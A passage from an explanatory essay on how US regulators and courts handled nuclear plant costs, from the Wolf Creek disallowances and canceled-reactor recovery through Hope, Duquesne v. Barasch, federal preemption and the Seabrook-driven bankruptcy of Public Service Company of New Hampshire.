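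The second figure depended heavily on two old generating units, Hawthorn 1 and 2. Kansas City Power & Light had retired them at the end of 1984, about seven years early, but they could run again after some repairs. The commission said the company had retired them only in an accounting sense, and it counted their 130 megawatts as available. Without them, the company's surplus would have been 184 megawatts. The commission left out two other Hawthorn units, although the evidence about them was similar.

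Kansas Gas and Electric argued that its old gas and oil units were the surplus, since it had built Wolf Creek to replace them. The court answered that the surplus existed only because of Wolf Creek, and that the commission could choose which plant to exclude. The estimate of the surplus seems reasonable in retrospect. According to the *Letter to Our Stockholders* in the company's 1987 annual report, it had 2,399 megawatts of capacity that year and a peak demand of 1,653. A 20 percent margin above that peak leaves 415 megawatts unneeded. The peak was also slightly lower than in 1983.

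The economic-value deduction was more unusual. The commission took the cost of building a coal plant, added an allowance for Wolf Creek's lower running costs, and arrived at a value of $1,290 a kilowatt. For the part of the plant that customers needed, it allowed the companies no return on what they had spent above that value. It did not apply this deduction to the cooperative, whose customers were also its owners and would have borne the loss anyway. It also deducted nothing for surplus capacity, because it found that the cooperative had none.

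The court upheld the whole order in June 1986. It emphasized that the companies would get back every dollar they had prudently spent, and that the excluded amounts could start earning a return later. The 1984 law required the commission to consider whether a utility had taken risks that were inappropriate for the public, and the court read this as permission to divide the cost of those risks between investors and customers.

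Chief Justice Schroeder dissented. The commission's own lawyer had conceded that the decision to build Wolf Creek was prudent, and Schroeder attributed about half of the cost increase to federal safety rules that the companies could not avoid. He called the economic-value deduction a "double-whammy" because it applied to capacity that the commission had just found customers needed. He also knew of no court that had approved anything like it. Commissions in Idaho, Illinois and Iowa had rejected the idea. The Iowa commission had refused to value the Callaway reactor as if it were a coal plant, because choosing nuclear power had been prudent in the 1970s.

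Schroeder was right that the commission was changing the terms after the companies had spent most of the money, since the law came seven years after construction began. His complaint about double counting is less convincing, because the surplus deduction covered capacity that customers didn't need, and the economic-value deduction covered the excessive price of the capacity they did need.

Kansas City Power & Light also served customers in Missouri, where regulators handled the same reactor differently. In April 1986 the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Report and Order* disallowed $126 million, about 14 percent of the company's Missouri investment in the plant, for unreasonable or unexplained costs and poor management. The commission found that about 75 percent of the plant would still be surplus in 1990. It partly blamed the company, because managers should have known that properly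 maintaining their coal, oil and gas plants would delay the need for Wolf Creek. But it let shareholders earn half their normal return on the surplus, and lenders received all their interest.

If lenders financed half of $100 million of surplus plant at 8 percent and shareholders financed the other half at 12 percent, Missouri would withhold $3 million of the first-year return. Kansas would withhold the entire $10 million, before any deferred financing costs.

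Kansas later gave up much of its economic-value deduction. In March 1987 the commission approved a new rate plan that raised Wolf Creek's value from $1,290 to $2,376 a kilowatt, and Kansas Gas and Electric told its stockholders that this had effectively ended the litigation. Two months later the US Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *Kansas Gas & Electric Co. v. State Corp. Commission of Kansas* (1987), saying that one of the two questions was no longer in dispute and the other raised no substantial federal issue. The Kansas Statutes' *Valuation of property for rate making* (2023) still allowed the commission to exclude the cost of excess capacity or reduce the return on it.

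### Plants that never ran

By the end of 1982, American utilities had canceled 100 reactors, 45 percent of the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, and had spent about $10 billion on them. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined 21 cancellations that each cost more than $50 million and on which at least one commission had ruled. Some of these cancellations covered two reactors at the same site.

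Commissions first removed any imprudent spending, then chose among three treatments for the rest. Under full recovery, customers paid the remaining cost over several years, plus a return on the unpaid balance. Under amortization without a return, they paid the cost over several years but no return. Under no recovery, they paid none of the cost.

Suppose a utility prudently spends $100 million on a reactor and then cancels it, and the commission has customers repay $10 million at the end of each year for ten years. If investors could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, those payments are worth $61.4 million on the day of the ruling, so investors lose $38.6 million.

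| Treatment | Total paid by customers | Value of the payments at 10% | Investors' loss before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery over ten years | $155 million | $100 million | none |
| Ten years without a return | $100 million | $61.4 million | $38.6 million |
| No recovery | $0 | $0 | $100 million |

The commission can adjust the loss by changing the repayment period. Investors lose $24 million if repayment takes five years and $57 million if it takes twenty. Higher interest rates also increase the loss. At 13 percent, investors lose $46 million with ten-year repayment.

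A finished plant that customers don't need can be worse for investors than a canceled one. If a commission follows the Kansas approach and lets the utility recover $100 million over 30 years without a return, the payments have a present value of $31 million. If demand grows enough to put the whole amount in the rate base after five years, investors lose about $36 million, roughly the same as on the canceled reactor.

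Commissions usually allowed amortization without a return. In 16 of the 21 cancellations, at least one commission allowed partial recovery, with repayment spread over 2 to 20 years, most often 10. New York was the only state that consistently allowed full recovery. In five cancellations, at least one commission or court allowed no recovery.

The refusals often followed from the wording of state law. Ohio's commission granted partial recovery for two projects, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision because the law did not treat the cost of an abandoned plant as a cost of serving customers. Oregon's utility commissioner refused recovery because voters had passed a ballot measure in 1978 against charging customers for plants that were not in service. He did let the companies buy back some of their old low-interest bonds, which were trading below face value, and use the gain to offset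 the loss. Wyoming's commission said that the canceled plants were not "used and useful."

Some commissions adjusted the standard treatment. Virginia refused to let its utility recover any of the financing cost that had built up during construction (AFUDC) on two canceled Surry reactors. California did the same for most of the Sundesert project, so that investors would bear more of the risk that a plant might never be finished. North Carolina and Oklahoma were more generous and allowed a return on the money lenders had supplied, and Oklahoma also allowed a return on preferred shareholders' money. Both worried that the companies would otherwise be unable to pay for future service.

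Taxpayers also bore much of the loss. A utility can deduct the cost of a canceled plant from its taxable income, so the government collects less tax. The Energy Information Administration estimated how the cost of a typical cancellation would be divided if customers repaid it without also paying investors a return.

| Repayment period | Investors | Customers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13% | 65% | 22% |
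| 10 years | 28% | 30% | 43% |
| 20 years | 38% | 6% | 56% |

These are the study's middle estimates, and some don't add up to 100 because of rounding. Investors paid less than half in every case. Taxpayers paid more than investors did, which gave utilities a reason to cancel plants later in construction than they otherwise would have. Even when a commission refused all recovery, taxpayers bore about half the loss.

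Burns and colleagues found that utilities usually recovered most or all of their costs, but investors could still bear more than a quarter of the loss because the payments were spread over time. Ten payments of $10 million fully repay a $100 million cost in the accounts, but they are worth much less than $100 million today. Commissions often ordered long staff investigations of cost overruns at finished plants but seldom did so for abandoned ones, so some of the spending that customers repaid may not have been prudent.

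### Phasing in a large increase

Commissions could also soften a large rate increase without disallowing any of the cost. Under a phase-in plan, rates rise in steps. The utility records the money it has not yet collected, adds a return to compensate for the delay, and collects the total from customers later.

Suppose a new reactor justifies charging customers an extra $300 million a year, but the commission lets the utility collect only $100 million in the first year, $200 million in the second and the full amount in the third. By the end of the third year, the $300 million the utility postponed collecting has grown to $352 million at 10 percent interest. To recover that over the next five years, the utility must collect about $393 million a year before the extra charge falls back to $300 million. Customers pay more dollars in total, but the present value is the same at a 10 percent discount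 rate, and the utility loses nothing.

A disallowance permanently reduces what customers owe. A phase-in becomes a partial disallowance if the commission refuses to compensate the utility for the delay. In the example, customers would repay the original $300 million in five payments of $60 million, together worth only $227 million when repayment starts. The utility would be $125 million short.

Missouri's commission combined a phase-in with a disallowance for Wolf Creek. Kansas City Power & Light had asked for an immediate increase of about 52 percent, or $194.7 million a year. After its deductions, the commission allowed $78.2 million, which would have raised rates by 21.7 percent at once. It spread the increase over seven years, with rises of about 7 percent, then 5 percent, then 3.5 percent in each of the last five years. By the end, rates would be 33.4 percent higher, a larger total increase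 than if they had risen all at once.

Utilities often wanted phase-ins. In Kansas, both investor-owned companies had proposed one, and the court pointed this out when they later argued that the commission had no power to order it. A phase-in lowers bills for current customers and raises them for future ones. This is easier to defend for a reactor than for most spending, because future customers will use more of its output as demand grows.

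The disadvantage of a phase-in is that the utility reports income it hasn't received. Kansas Gas and Electric recorded its postponed charges as revenue, as its regulators permitted. In early 1988 it warned stockholders that a new accounting standard might force it to stop doing so and write off more than $96 million. A phase-in also depends on later commissioners being willing to raise rates years after the reactor opened.

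### Who should bear the loss

The argument against making customers pay for a plant they don't need or that never opened is that they did not choose it, could not stop it, and get no electricity from it. *Cancelled Utility Plant and Traditional Ratemaking Theories* (Poirier, 1985) described customers as seeing themselves as innocent bystanders to the utility's blunder. Customers of an ordinary company would not pay for its unsuccessful factory. A utility that expects to recover the cost of any prudent project also has less reason to reconsider when demand slows.

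Utilities reply that they built the plants because the law required them to be ready to serve everyone. If demand had kept growing by 7 percent a year, a company without enough capacity would have failed in that duty. Customers wanted protection against shortages, and the cost of an unneeded reactor is partly the cost of that protection.

Investors also point out that regulation denies them most of the gains from a successful plant. An ordinary company can use the profits from a successful factory to help pay for the ones that fail. Allison (1985) explained in *Imprudent Power Construction Projects* that a commission normally limits a utility's investors to the returns they could get from low-risk investments. If a reactor turns out to be a bargain, customers still pay only what it cost.

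Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a plant that is equally likely to be worth $1.4 billion or $600 million to customers, compared with the alternatives. An unregulated owner who could charge for the plant's full value would get $1 billion on average. A regulated utility that recovers its cost gets $1 billion either way. Under an economic-value limit, it gets $1 billion if the plant does well and $600 million if it does badly, an average of $800 million. Investors who expected this would not fund the plant unless the commission also allowed a higher return.

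This is a strong objection to introducing such a limit after construction has started, as Kansas did. It is weaker against the ordinary used-and-useful test, which was already old when utilities ordered these reactors. Investors had reason to expect that a plant might earn nothing if it served no customers, although they could not have predicted how a commission would measure excess capacity.

Baumol and Sidak question whether surplus capacity is useless. Some surplus is unavoidable when plants are large, and it also insures against an unexpected rise in demand or the failure of another plant. Commissions already accept this reasoning when they allow a reserve margin, and Baumol and Sidak think commissions tend to undervalue capacity beyond that margin. But insurance is worth no more than the cheapest way of getting it. Kansas City Power & Light could have kept 130 megawatts of old plant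 at Hawthorn ready for emergencies, probably for much less than the same capacity cost at Wolf Creek.

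## Staying within constitutional and federal limits

A utility that has to absorb the cost of a reactor can argue in court that the state has taken its property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies that rule to the states. Private investors own a utility's plants, but state law requires them to use those plants to serve the public. If a commission sets rates too low to compensate investors fairly for that use, the rates amount to confiscation and a court can overturn them.

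Federal law also bars states from regulating the radiation safety of reactors, and it generally bars them from reopening wholesale electricity prices that the federal energy regulator has approved.

### From the value of property to the effect of the rates

In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about grain elevators, the US Supreme Court let states control the prices of private businesses that affected the public. It told owners who disliked the result to complain to voters, not judges. But in a series of later railroad and turnpike cases, judges began checking that rates left something for investors, as Madden (1989) describes in *Takings Clause Analysis of Utility Ratemaking Decisions*.

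Under *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), those judges measured the present value of the property a company used to serve the public, and the company was entitled to a fair return on that value. A utility that spent $1 billion on a plant that turned out to be worth $1.4 billion could earn a return on $1.4 billion, but it earned nothing on a plant it canceled. Investors therefore had a chance of gain to balance the risk of loss. Kansas did not offer that chance when it limited the return on Wolf Creek to the plant's economic value.

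The value was hard to determine because companies seldom sold power plants, so there was no market price. A commission could not calculate the value from the plant's earnings either, because those depended on the rates it was about to set. Cases usually became arguments about what it would cost to rebuild the property. Cudahy (1991) points out in *Shedding Light on Duquesne* that the rule began as a victory for customers. Prices had been falling for decades, so rebuilding the railroad in *Smyth* would have cost less than the original construction. Utilities came to like the rule later, when they expected rebuilding to cost more.

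Justice Brandeis proposed a different minimum in 1923, in the same opinion from which commissions took the presumption of prudence. He argued that investors devote capital, rather than specific property, to public use, and should therefore earn a return on whatever they had prudently spent, even on property that later proved useless. In exchange, they would give up any gain when a plant turned out to be worth more than it cost.

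The U.S. Supreme Court stopped requiring the fair-value method in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). Cleveland and Akron had complained about the price of gas from Hope, a West Virginia subsidiary of Standard Oil. The Federal Power Commission, which regulated gas sales between states, ordered Hope to cut its yearly revenue by at least $3.6 million. The commission set the rate base at $33.7 million, based on actual costs, and allowed a 6.5 percent return. Hope wanted 8 percent on $66 million, its estimate of what its property would cost to rebuild.

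| | Rate base | Return | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope's request | $66.0 million | 8% | $5.28 million |
| Commission's order | $33.7 million | 6.5% | $2.19 million |

The Court upheld the order without deciding whether every step of the calculation was right. It judged "the impact of the rate order" rather than the theory behind it. Rates were acceptable if the company could operate successfully, stay financially sound, attract capital and compensate investors for their risks. The return to shareholders should match what they could earn in other businesses with similar risks. Anyone challenging a rate order had to show convincingly that its consequences were unreasonable.

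The Court took Hope's own history as a sign that the $66 million rate base was inflated. On that base, the company would have earned only 3.27 percent a year from 1937 to 1940, yet in those years it kept its property in good condition and never asked for an increase. The Court decided the case under a federal gas statute but added that the Constitution required no more than the statute did.

The *Hope* test helps commissions because a utility cannot overturn its rates by finding a single error in the calculation. A commission could meet the *Hope* standard using the prudence test, the used-and-useful test or some mixture of the two. But the Court did not explain how low a company's earnings had to fall before the rates became confiscatory.

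### Duquesne and the four canceled reactors

Commissions applied *Hope* for 45 years before the Supreme Court returned to the subject in a case about nuclear plants. In 1967, Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power joined three other utilities in a plan to build seven large reactors. The group canceled four of them in 1980, after the oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island had changed the outlook for electricity demand and nuclear power. Duquesne had spent $34,697,389 on the four canceled reactors, and Pennsylvania Power $9,569,665.

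Pennsylvania's commission investigated and found that the companies had acted prudently at every stage, including in their decision to stop. In January 1983 it let Duquesne recover its spending over ten years without earning a return on it. The first payment was $3.5 million, part of a rate increase of $105.8 million. Pennsylvania Power later got similar treatment.

But on December 30, 1982, about a month before Duquesne's case closed, Pennsylvania had enacted a law on plants that were not in service. Under the law, their construction costs could not be included in the rate base or "otherwise included in the rates". The commission thought this barred only a return on the canceled plants. The state's consumer advocate, David Barasch, thought it barred the ten yearly payments as well, and in 1987 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court agreed with him, so customers would pay nothing for the four reactors.

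The companies appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court and lost, eight to one, in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion applied the *Hope* standard to each company as a whole instead of to the canceled plants.

| | Duquesne Light | Pennsylvania Power |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the canceled reactors | $34.7 million | $9.6 million |
| As a share of the rate base | 1.9% | 2.4% |
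| Cut in yearly revenue | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Allowed return on common shareholders' money | 16.14% | 15.72% |

Neither company had argued that losing this revenue would endanger its finances or stop it from raising money. Rehnquist added that the commission could lawfully have reached the same result by allowing the yearly payments and reducing the return on shareholders' money. Common shareholders had put up about $660 million, or 37 percent, of Duquesne's rate base of nearly $1.8 billion. Taking $3.5 million a year from them has roughly the same effect, before tax, as lowering their return from 16.14 to 15.6 percent, which few people would call confiscation.

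The companies also objected that the legislature had interfered with the commission's job of balancing investors against customers. Rehnquist answered that setting rates is legislative work, so a legislature may give its commission specific instructions. He also accepted Pennsylvania's mix of methods, which valued working plants at cost but applied the used-and-useful test to abandoned ones, reasoning that an inconsistency that hurts a utility in one part of a rate case may be made up in another. The Court refused an industry association's request to make Brandeis's prudent-investment rule a constitutional requirement.

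In *Duquesne*, the Supreme Court noted that a utility's risks come largely from the method its regulator uses to set rates, because a monopoly selling an essential service faces few ordinary market risks. It warned that arbitrarily switching methods so that investors bore the losses from bad plants but never got the gains from good ones "would raise serious constitutional questions". A state could value every plant at cost, or every plant at its current worth, but it could not safely choose whichever was lower each time.

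The Court decided that Pennsylvania had not done this. The state had relied mainly on cost throughout, and had already denied utilities a return on some abandoned plants. But it did switch back and forth on whether utilities could recover the original investment. In October 1985, too late for Duquesne, the legislature again let the commission repay prudent spending on canceled plants. Shareholders lost $44 million largely because of when the commission heard their cases. The loss was probably too small for the Court to see a pattern of exploitation.

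### Which investment counts

Justice Scalia, joined by Justices White and O'Connor, agreed with the result but noted that a court must decide which investment to measure a return against before it can decide whether the return is fair. The majority had not had to answer that question. Scalia thought that all prudent spending might have to count as part of the investment, even if the state kept some of it out of the rate base. Justice Blackmun dissented on grounds unrelated to confiscation. He thought the appeal had come too early because Pennsylvania's court had sent the cases back to the commission to set new rates.

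Scalia's question mattered little to Duquesne because the canceled reactors were a small part of the company, but it could have decided the case for Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the main owner of Seabrook. Madden reports that the company had prudently invested at least $1.6 billion, about four times its rate base, which excluded the unfinished reactor under state law. At an illustrative return of 12 percent, the company would earn $48 million a year on a rate base of $400 million. That looks fair as a return on the plants serving customers, but it is only 3 percent of what investors had prudently put in.

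Madden concluded that courts should count all prudent investment when judging whether a return is adequate. A commission could then not make a low return look adequate by leaving out most of the investment. It would not have to allow a full return on all prudent investment, though, because courts applying the *Hope* test also weigh customers' interests.

### A utility in financial distress

Two years before *Duquesne*, a company with a much larger loss did better in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, at least for a time. *Jersey Cent. Power & Light Co. v. F.E.R.C* (1987) concerned the Forked River reactor in New Jersey, which Jersey Central had abandoned in 1980 after investing $397 million. Everyone agreed that the investment had been prudent when the company made it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, rather than the state, set the rates because the case involved sales to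 six wholesale customers.

The federal commission let Jersey Central recover the $397 million over fifteen years. The company also asked for enough to pay interest and preferred dividends on the part it had not yet recovered. It did not ask for any return for its common shareholders, who are paid only after preferred shareholders receive their fixed dividend. The commission refused this request without a hearing because its earlier decisions did not allow any return on an abandoned plant.

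Jersey Central said it could not afford this. It relied on a credit agreement for short-term loans, and the lenders could end that agreement at any time. If they did, the company would also have to buy back its recent long-term securities. Standard & Poor's rated its senior debt BB-, below investment grade.

Judge Bork wrote that these facts, if true, would probably show that the rates violated the company's rights under *Hope*. The commission could not rely on having followed its own rules, because under *Hope* the result matters more than the method. The court threw out the order and told the commission to hold a hearing. Four judges of the D.C. Circuit dissented. The court had already issued two opinions in the case and withdrawn both.

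Jersey Central won only the chance to prove its case. The court did not order customers to pay for Forked River or hold that a company in trouble must always get higher rates. Under *Hope*, regulation does not guarantee a profit. The outcomes for Jersey Central and Duquesne are fairly consistent, because only Jersey Central offered evidence that the order threatened its access to credit.

Most utilities have to make this argument in state courts because, as Madden notes, the federal Johnson Act generally keeps federal courts from interfering in state rate cases. The US Supreme Court can still review a state court's decision, but it had rarely done so since *Hope*. The constitutional limit on commissions therefore depends heavily on how state judges apply a test that has no numerical standard.

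### The price of a one-sided risk

In *Duquesne*, the Court relied partly on the assumption that if a state's rules made investment riskier, its commission would allow a higher return to make up for it. Kolbe and Tye (1991), in *The Duquesne Opinion*, doubted that commissions did or could do this.

They compared a utility's shares to a risky corporate bond. Suppose investors pay $1,000 for a bond that promises $1,135 in a year. They have a 73 percent chance of getting the full amount, and if the borrower defaults they get $1,055 on average. The bond promises 13.5 percent, but investors expect only 11.3 percent. If the borrower paid 11.3 percent when it didn't default, investors would earn less on average than they needed.

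A disallowance works like a default. Suppose investors put $100 into a reactor for a year and could earn 10 percent on something equally risky, so they need to expect $110. There is a 10 percent chance that the commission will take away half of their payoff, including the return. If the commission allows a return of *r* on projects that succeed:

**0.9 × $100 × (1 + r) + 0.1 × $50 × (1 + r) = $110**

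The left side simplifies to $95 × (1 + r), so *r* must be about 15.8 percent. If the commission allowed only the 10 percent cost of capital, investors would expect to get back $104.50, a return of 4.5 percent.

Kolbe and Tye's own formula assumes that investors lose half their original capital and receive no return when the plant fails. That raises the required return in this example to 16.7 percent. They used a 15 percent cost of capital, which was more realistic for the early 1980s, and calculated the return investors would need for different risks in a single year.

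| Chance of a disallowance during the year | Return needed if investors lose half their capital | Return needed if they lose it all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 1% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| 5% | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 22.2% | 27.8% |
| 25% | 36.7% | 53.3% |

A commission would find the higher figures hard to defend in public, and paying them could make matters worse. If it added the premium to the allowance for funds used during construction (AFUDC), the reactor's cost would grow faster, which would make cancellation more likely and justify a still higher premium. The commission also influences the risk it is supposed to insure. Kolbe and Tye imagined a gunfighter who invites a newcomer to play poker but keeps the right to change the rules. If the gunfighter can also take back any money he offers as compensation, no amount will persuade the newcomer to play.

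They also thought the Court had understated Duquesne's loss. Lenders and preferred shareholders would still get their usual payments, so common shareholders bore the whole loss. Measured against their investment alone, it was 5.3 percent, not 1.9 percent. The Court also didn't limit how many times a state could impose a "slight" loss.

### Replies to Kolbe and Tye

Some critics replied that investors had always known about the prudence test, so the returns they accepted already included compensation for it. Kolbe and Tye answered that this could not be true if commissions had set the allowed return equal to the cost of capital, as commissions said they were trying to do. They thought investors had accepted the missing premium for decades because disallowances were so rare that it was negligible, but by the 1980s it was large enough to matter.

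Other critics thought that the usual measures of the cost of capital already covered the risk of disallowances. One method estimates investors' expected return from a company's dividends and share price. Investors who fear disallowances pay less for the shares, so the price reflects that fear. But the method estimates the return that investors expect after accounting for possible losses. For investors to earn that return on average, the commission has to allow a higher return when it disallows nothing.

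Critics also argued that investors could protect themselves by owning shares in many companies. Spreading investments this way makes returns steadier but doesn't reduce the average loss. An investor with equal stakes in twenty reactors, each with a 10 percent chance of losing half its value, would still lose 5 percent on average.

Cudahy, a federal judge who had served on Wisconsin's commission in the 1970s, replied that Kolbe and Tye might be "on to something" about the premium, and he would have let Duquesne recover its money over ten years. But he did not accept that regulators had broken an agreement with investors. The used-and-useful test was old, he argued, and the mistakes had simply grown larger. Customers were also a party to any such agreement, and they could hardly be expected to understand why they should pay for a plant that gave them nothing. He called the result a "regulatory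 glitch but not a constitutional mistake".

Cudahy also showed that a commission can adjust the return. In 1974 Wisconsin raised the allowed return to cover the financing of unfinished plants, up to 10 percent of the rate base, without putting the plants in the rate base. That was easier than pricing the risk of a disallowance, because the commission knew how much the utility was spending on construction, but nobody knew the chance that a reactor would fail.

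Kolbe and Tye's arithmetic is correct, but it does not prove that Duquesne's shareholders were underpaid. The canceled reactors were about 2 percent of the company's rate base. By Kolbe and Tye's estimate, even a premium of 50 percentage points on those reactors would have required only one extra percentage point on the company as a whole. The allowed return might have included that extra point by accident, and the companies never showed that it did not. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's evidence of generous returns over four decades makes it more plausible that it did. Kolbe and Tye's argument is much stronger for a company with most of its money in one reactor, because a small increase in the overall return could not cover the risk.

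### Safety belongs to the federal government

The Constitution's takings rule concerns how much a state pays investors. Federal law also limits a state's reasons for refusing a reactor. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a reactor is safe enough to build and run. States decide whether they need more electricity, what kind of plant should supply it and what customers should pay.

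California tested that division in 1976 by halting approval of new reactors until a state energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of highly radioactive waste. Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison sued, arguing that this was a safety rule and that federal law overrode it. They won in the trial court but lost on appeal.

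In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that California could keep its ban. According to *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983), the decision surprised many observers because the Court had deferred to federal nuclear regulators in two other cases that term.

The Court accepted most of the utilities' account of federal power. A state could not ban reactors, even temporarily, because it thought them unsafe. It also could not regulate how companies built or ran them, whatever its reasons. But California said its concern was money. Reactors were filling their storage pools with used fuel, and without a permanent place to put it, utilities might face unpredictable costs or have to shut plants down. A legislative committee had described the waste problem as "largely economic or the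 result of poor planning, *not* safety related".

The utilities replied that the law did not mention cost, and that California already had a commission to judge whether each reactor made economic sense. The Court answered that nobody could estimate the cost of disposal until the government had chosen a method. This uncertainty was the same for every reactor, so the legislature could deal with them all at once. The federal government wanted to promote nuclear power, but Congress had not told states to accept it regardless of cost.

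The justices declined to look for California's true motive because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. The search also seemed pointless here because states' power to decide whether new plants were needed was already enough "to permit a State so inclined to halt" nuclear construction by refusing permits one at a time on economic grounds. If states were misusing that power, Congress could take it away.

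But a state cannot always protect a safety rule by calling it economic. In 2013 another federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that would have let the legislature close the Vermont Yankee reactor by withholding its approval. The judges examined the legislative record and concluded that concern about radiation had motivated the laws. A commission therefore takes a legal risk if it cites falling demand while its members talk about meltdowns.

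### Wholesale costs and Grand Gulf

A state can lose control of a reactor's cost if the company that owns the reactor does not sell directly to the public. Middle South Utilities, which owned electric companies in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi, put its Grand Gulf reactor in a separate subsidiary that sold the power wholesale to the group's local companies. According to the Supreme Court's account, quoted in *The Constitutional Limits of the Power to Regulate* (Gould, 1990), the group had expected to pay about $1.2 billion for two units, but a single unit cost more than $3 billion. The cost per kilowatt rose from about $500 to $2,933.

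The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission divided the cost of the Grand Gulf nuclear plant among the local companies and ordered Mississippi Power & Light to take 33 percent. Mississippi's Supreme Court held that the state commission had to decide whether building the plant had been prudent before letting the company charge customers for that share. In *Mississippi Power & Light v. Mississippi* (1988), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the state had to let the company pass the cost on to its customers once the federal agency had approved the wholesale price and required the company to pay it.

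Suppose a federal order requires a local utility to pay $300 million a year for its share of a reactor. If the state let the utility collect only $200 million from customers, federal law would still require it to pay the other $100 million. The state would in effect be overruling the federal agency. A state that thinks the reactor was a mistake has to make that case to the federal agency, which may judge prudence differently. State and federal regulators had already given the owners of the canceled Pilgrim II reactor opposite answers on prudence.

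If a utility chooses expensive wholesale power when cheaper power is available elsewhere, its state commission may still be able to question the choice, though not the price. Mississippi's commission couldn't do this because the federal agency had ordered the purchase.

### If the commission wants to stop the technology

These rulings give a commission more power over reactors that companies have not yet built. It can refuse a permit because the state does not need the electricity or because another source is cheaper. It can also announce in advance that customers will not pay for an unfinished plant, or for costs above those of the best alternative. Investors who dislike these terms can decline to invest, so they have much less reason to complain of confiscation. The 1983 ruling suggests that a court will accept such a decision even if some commissioners dislike nuclear power, as long as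 the economic reasons are real and the refusal is not based on safety.

Once the company has spent the money, the commission's legal position depends on the size of the loss. Suppose Duquesne had prudently spent $500 million on the canceled reactors instead of $35 million. Denying all recovery would have wiped out about three-quarters of its $660 million in common equity. The company could then have argued, as Jersey Central did, that it would be unable to borrow, and the Court's reasoning about a 1.9 percent loss would not have settled the case.

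A commission that waits until a reactor is nearly finished may therefore have to charge customers for part of the plant to keep the utility solvent. Mismanagement is its best ground for refusing the rest, since investors have no clear constitutional claim to recover money that managers wasted. But a commission that has already decided to penalize nuclear power may be tempted to overstate the waste, and state courts can send such figures back, as one did with half of the delay costs at Shoreham.

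Treating reactors differently from other plants also carries some legal risk. Pennsylvania's law and the ordinary used-and-useful test applied to every kind of electric plant. A commission that valued gas plants at cost but reactors at the lower of cost or market value would come closer to the one-sided switching that the U.S. Supreme Court warned about. It might defend the difference by showing that reactors have a worse record of cost overruns. It would be safer to adopt the rule before anyone orders a reactor and to allow a return that reflects investors' added risk. But a return high enough to satisfy Kolbe and Tye might attract builders again, which such a commission wants to avoid.

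## Tracing what disallowances did to the utilities

A utility must report the loss from a disallowance to investors without waiting for the courts to rule on it. In 1986 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, issued a standard on abandoned plants and disallowed construction costs. According to the accounting firm PwC, a utility must record the loss once a disallowance is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. If the plant is new, the utility writes off the disallowed cost dollar for dollar.

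### From the order to the balance sheet

Suppose a utility has a rate base of $5 billion, with $2 billion from shareholders and $3 billion from lenders at 10 percent interest. The commission allows shareholders a return of 12 percent, so the overall return is 10.8 percent. The commission then disallows $500 million.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $3,000 million | $3,000 million |
| Shareholders' equity | $2,000 million | $1,500 million |
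| Equity as a share of capital | 40% | 33% |
| Allowed return on the rate base | $540 million | $486 million |
| Interest | $300 million | $300 million |
| Profit left for shareholders | $240 million | $186 million |

The write-off equals about two years of profit, but it uses no cash, because the company already spent the money during construction. The lower revenue afterwards does reduce its cash. If the company had been paying $170 million a year in dividends, the profit left for new equipment falls from $70 million to $16 million, and it will probably have to cut the dividend or borrow more.

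Borrowing also becomes harder because lenders have less protection: the allowed return used to cover the interest bill 1.8 times and now covers it about 1.6 times. If lenders charge 11 percent instead of 10 when the company replaces $1 billion of old debt, its interest costs rise by $10 million a year. Commissions normally pass interest costs on to customers, who would then lose part of what the disallowance saved them.

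A commission can force a write-off even if it lets the utility recover every dollar it spent. If customers repay the cost of a canceled reactor over several years without also paying a return, the 1986 standard requires the utility to discount those payments at its borrowing rate and record the shortfall as an immediate loss. A similar rule applies to a new plant that earns no return for an extended period.

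Martin and colleagues (2000), in *The effects of SFAS no.90 on nuclear electric utilities*, identified 57 companies that wrote off a total of $17.7 billion under this accounting standard, an average of about $310 million each. The total includes abandoned reactors as well as disallowances. Many of these companies cut their dividends around the time the standard came out, and their shares did somewhat worse than those of similar utilities. But Martin and colleagues considered other explanations for both more plausible. Investors had probably already marked down the shares of companies with troubled reactors.

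The industry's worst years also came before most of the largest disallowances. According to the Congressional Budget Office, utility shares traded in 1980 at 73 percent of book value, the value of the company's assets in its accounts. Selling new shares at that price to finance a reactor reduces the value of existing shares. By May 1985 share prices had recovered to 108 percent of book value. The companies still in trouble were mostly those trying to finish large construction programs. They were short of cash before any commission had decided how much of the cost of the finished plant to charge to customers.

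### Public Service Company of New Hampshire

On January 28, 1988, Public Service Company of New Hampshire became the first major investor-owned utility to file for bankruptcy since the Great Depression, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Claims Bankruptcy as Seabrook Delays Mount*. It filed under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it negotiates with its creditors. According to the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Appeal of Richards* (1991), the company attributed the filing to the size of its investment in the Seabrook reactor, the delay in licensing the plant, and the state's ban on charging customers for unfinished plants.

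Construction was nearly complete by October 1986. To get its operating license, the plant needed evacuation plans for nearby communities, including six in Massachusetts. Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit any, saying no plan could work. Massachusetts had no power to regulate the reactor's safety, but withholding the plans could delay the license. The Federal Emergency Management Agency rejected New Hampshire's plans because they would not protect summer crowds on the beaches.

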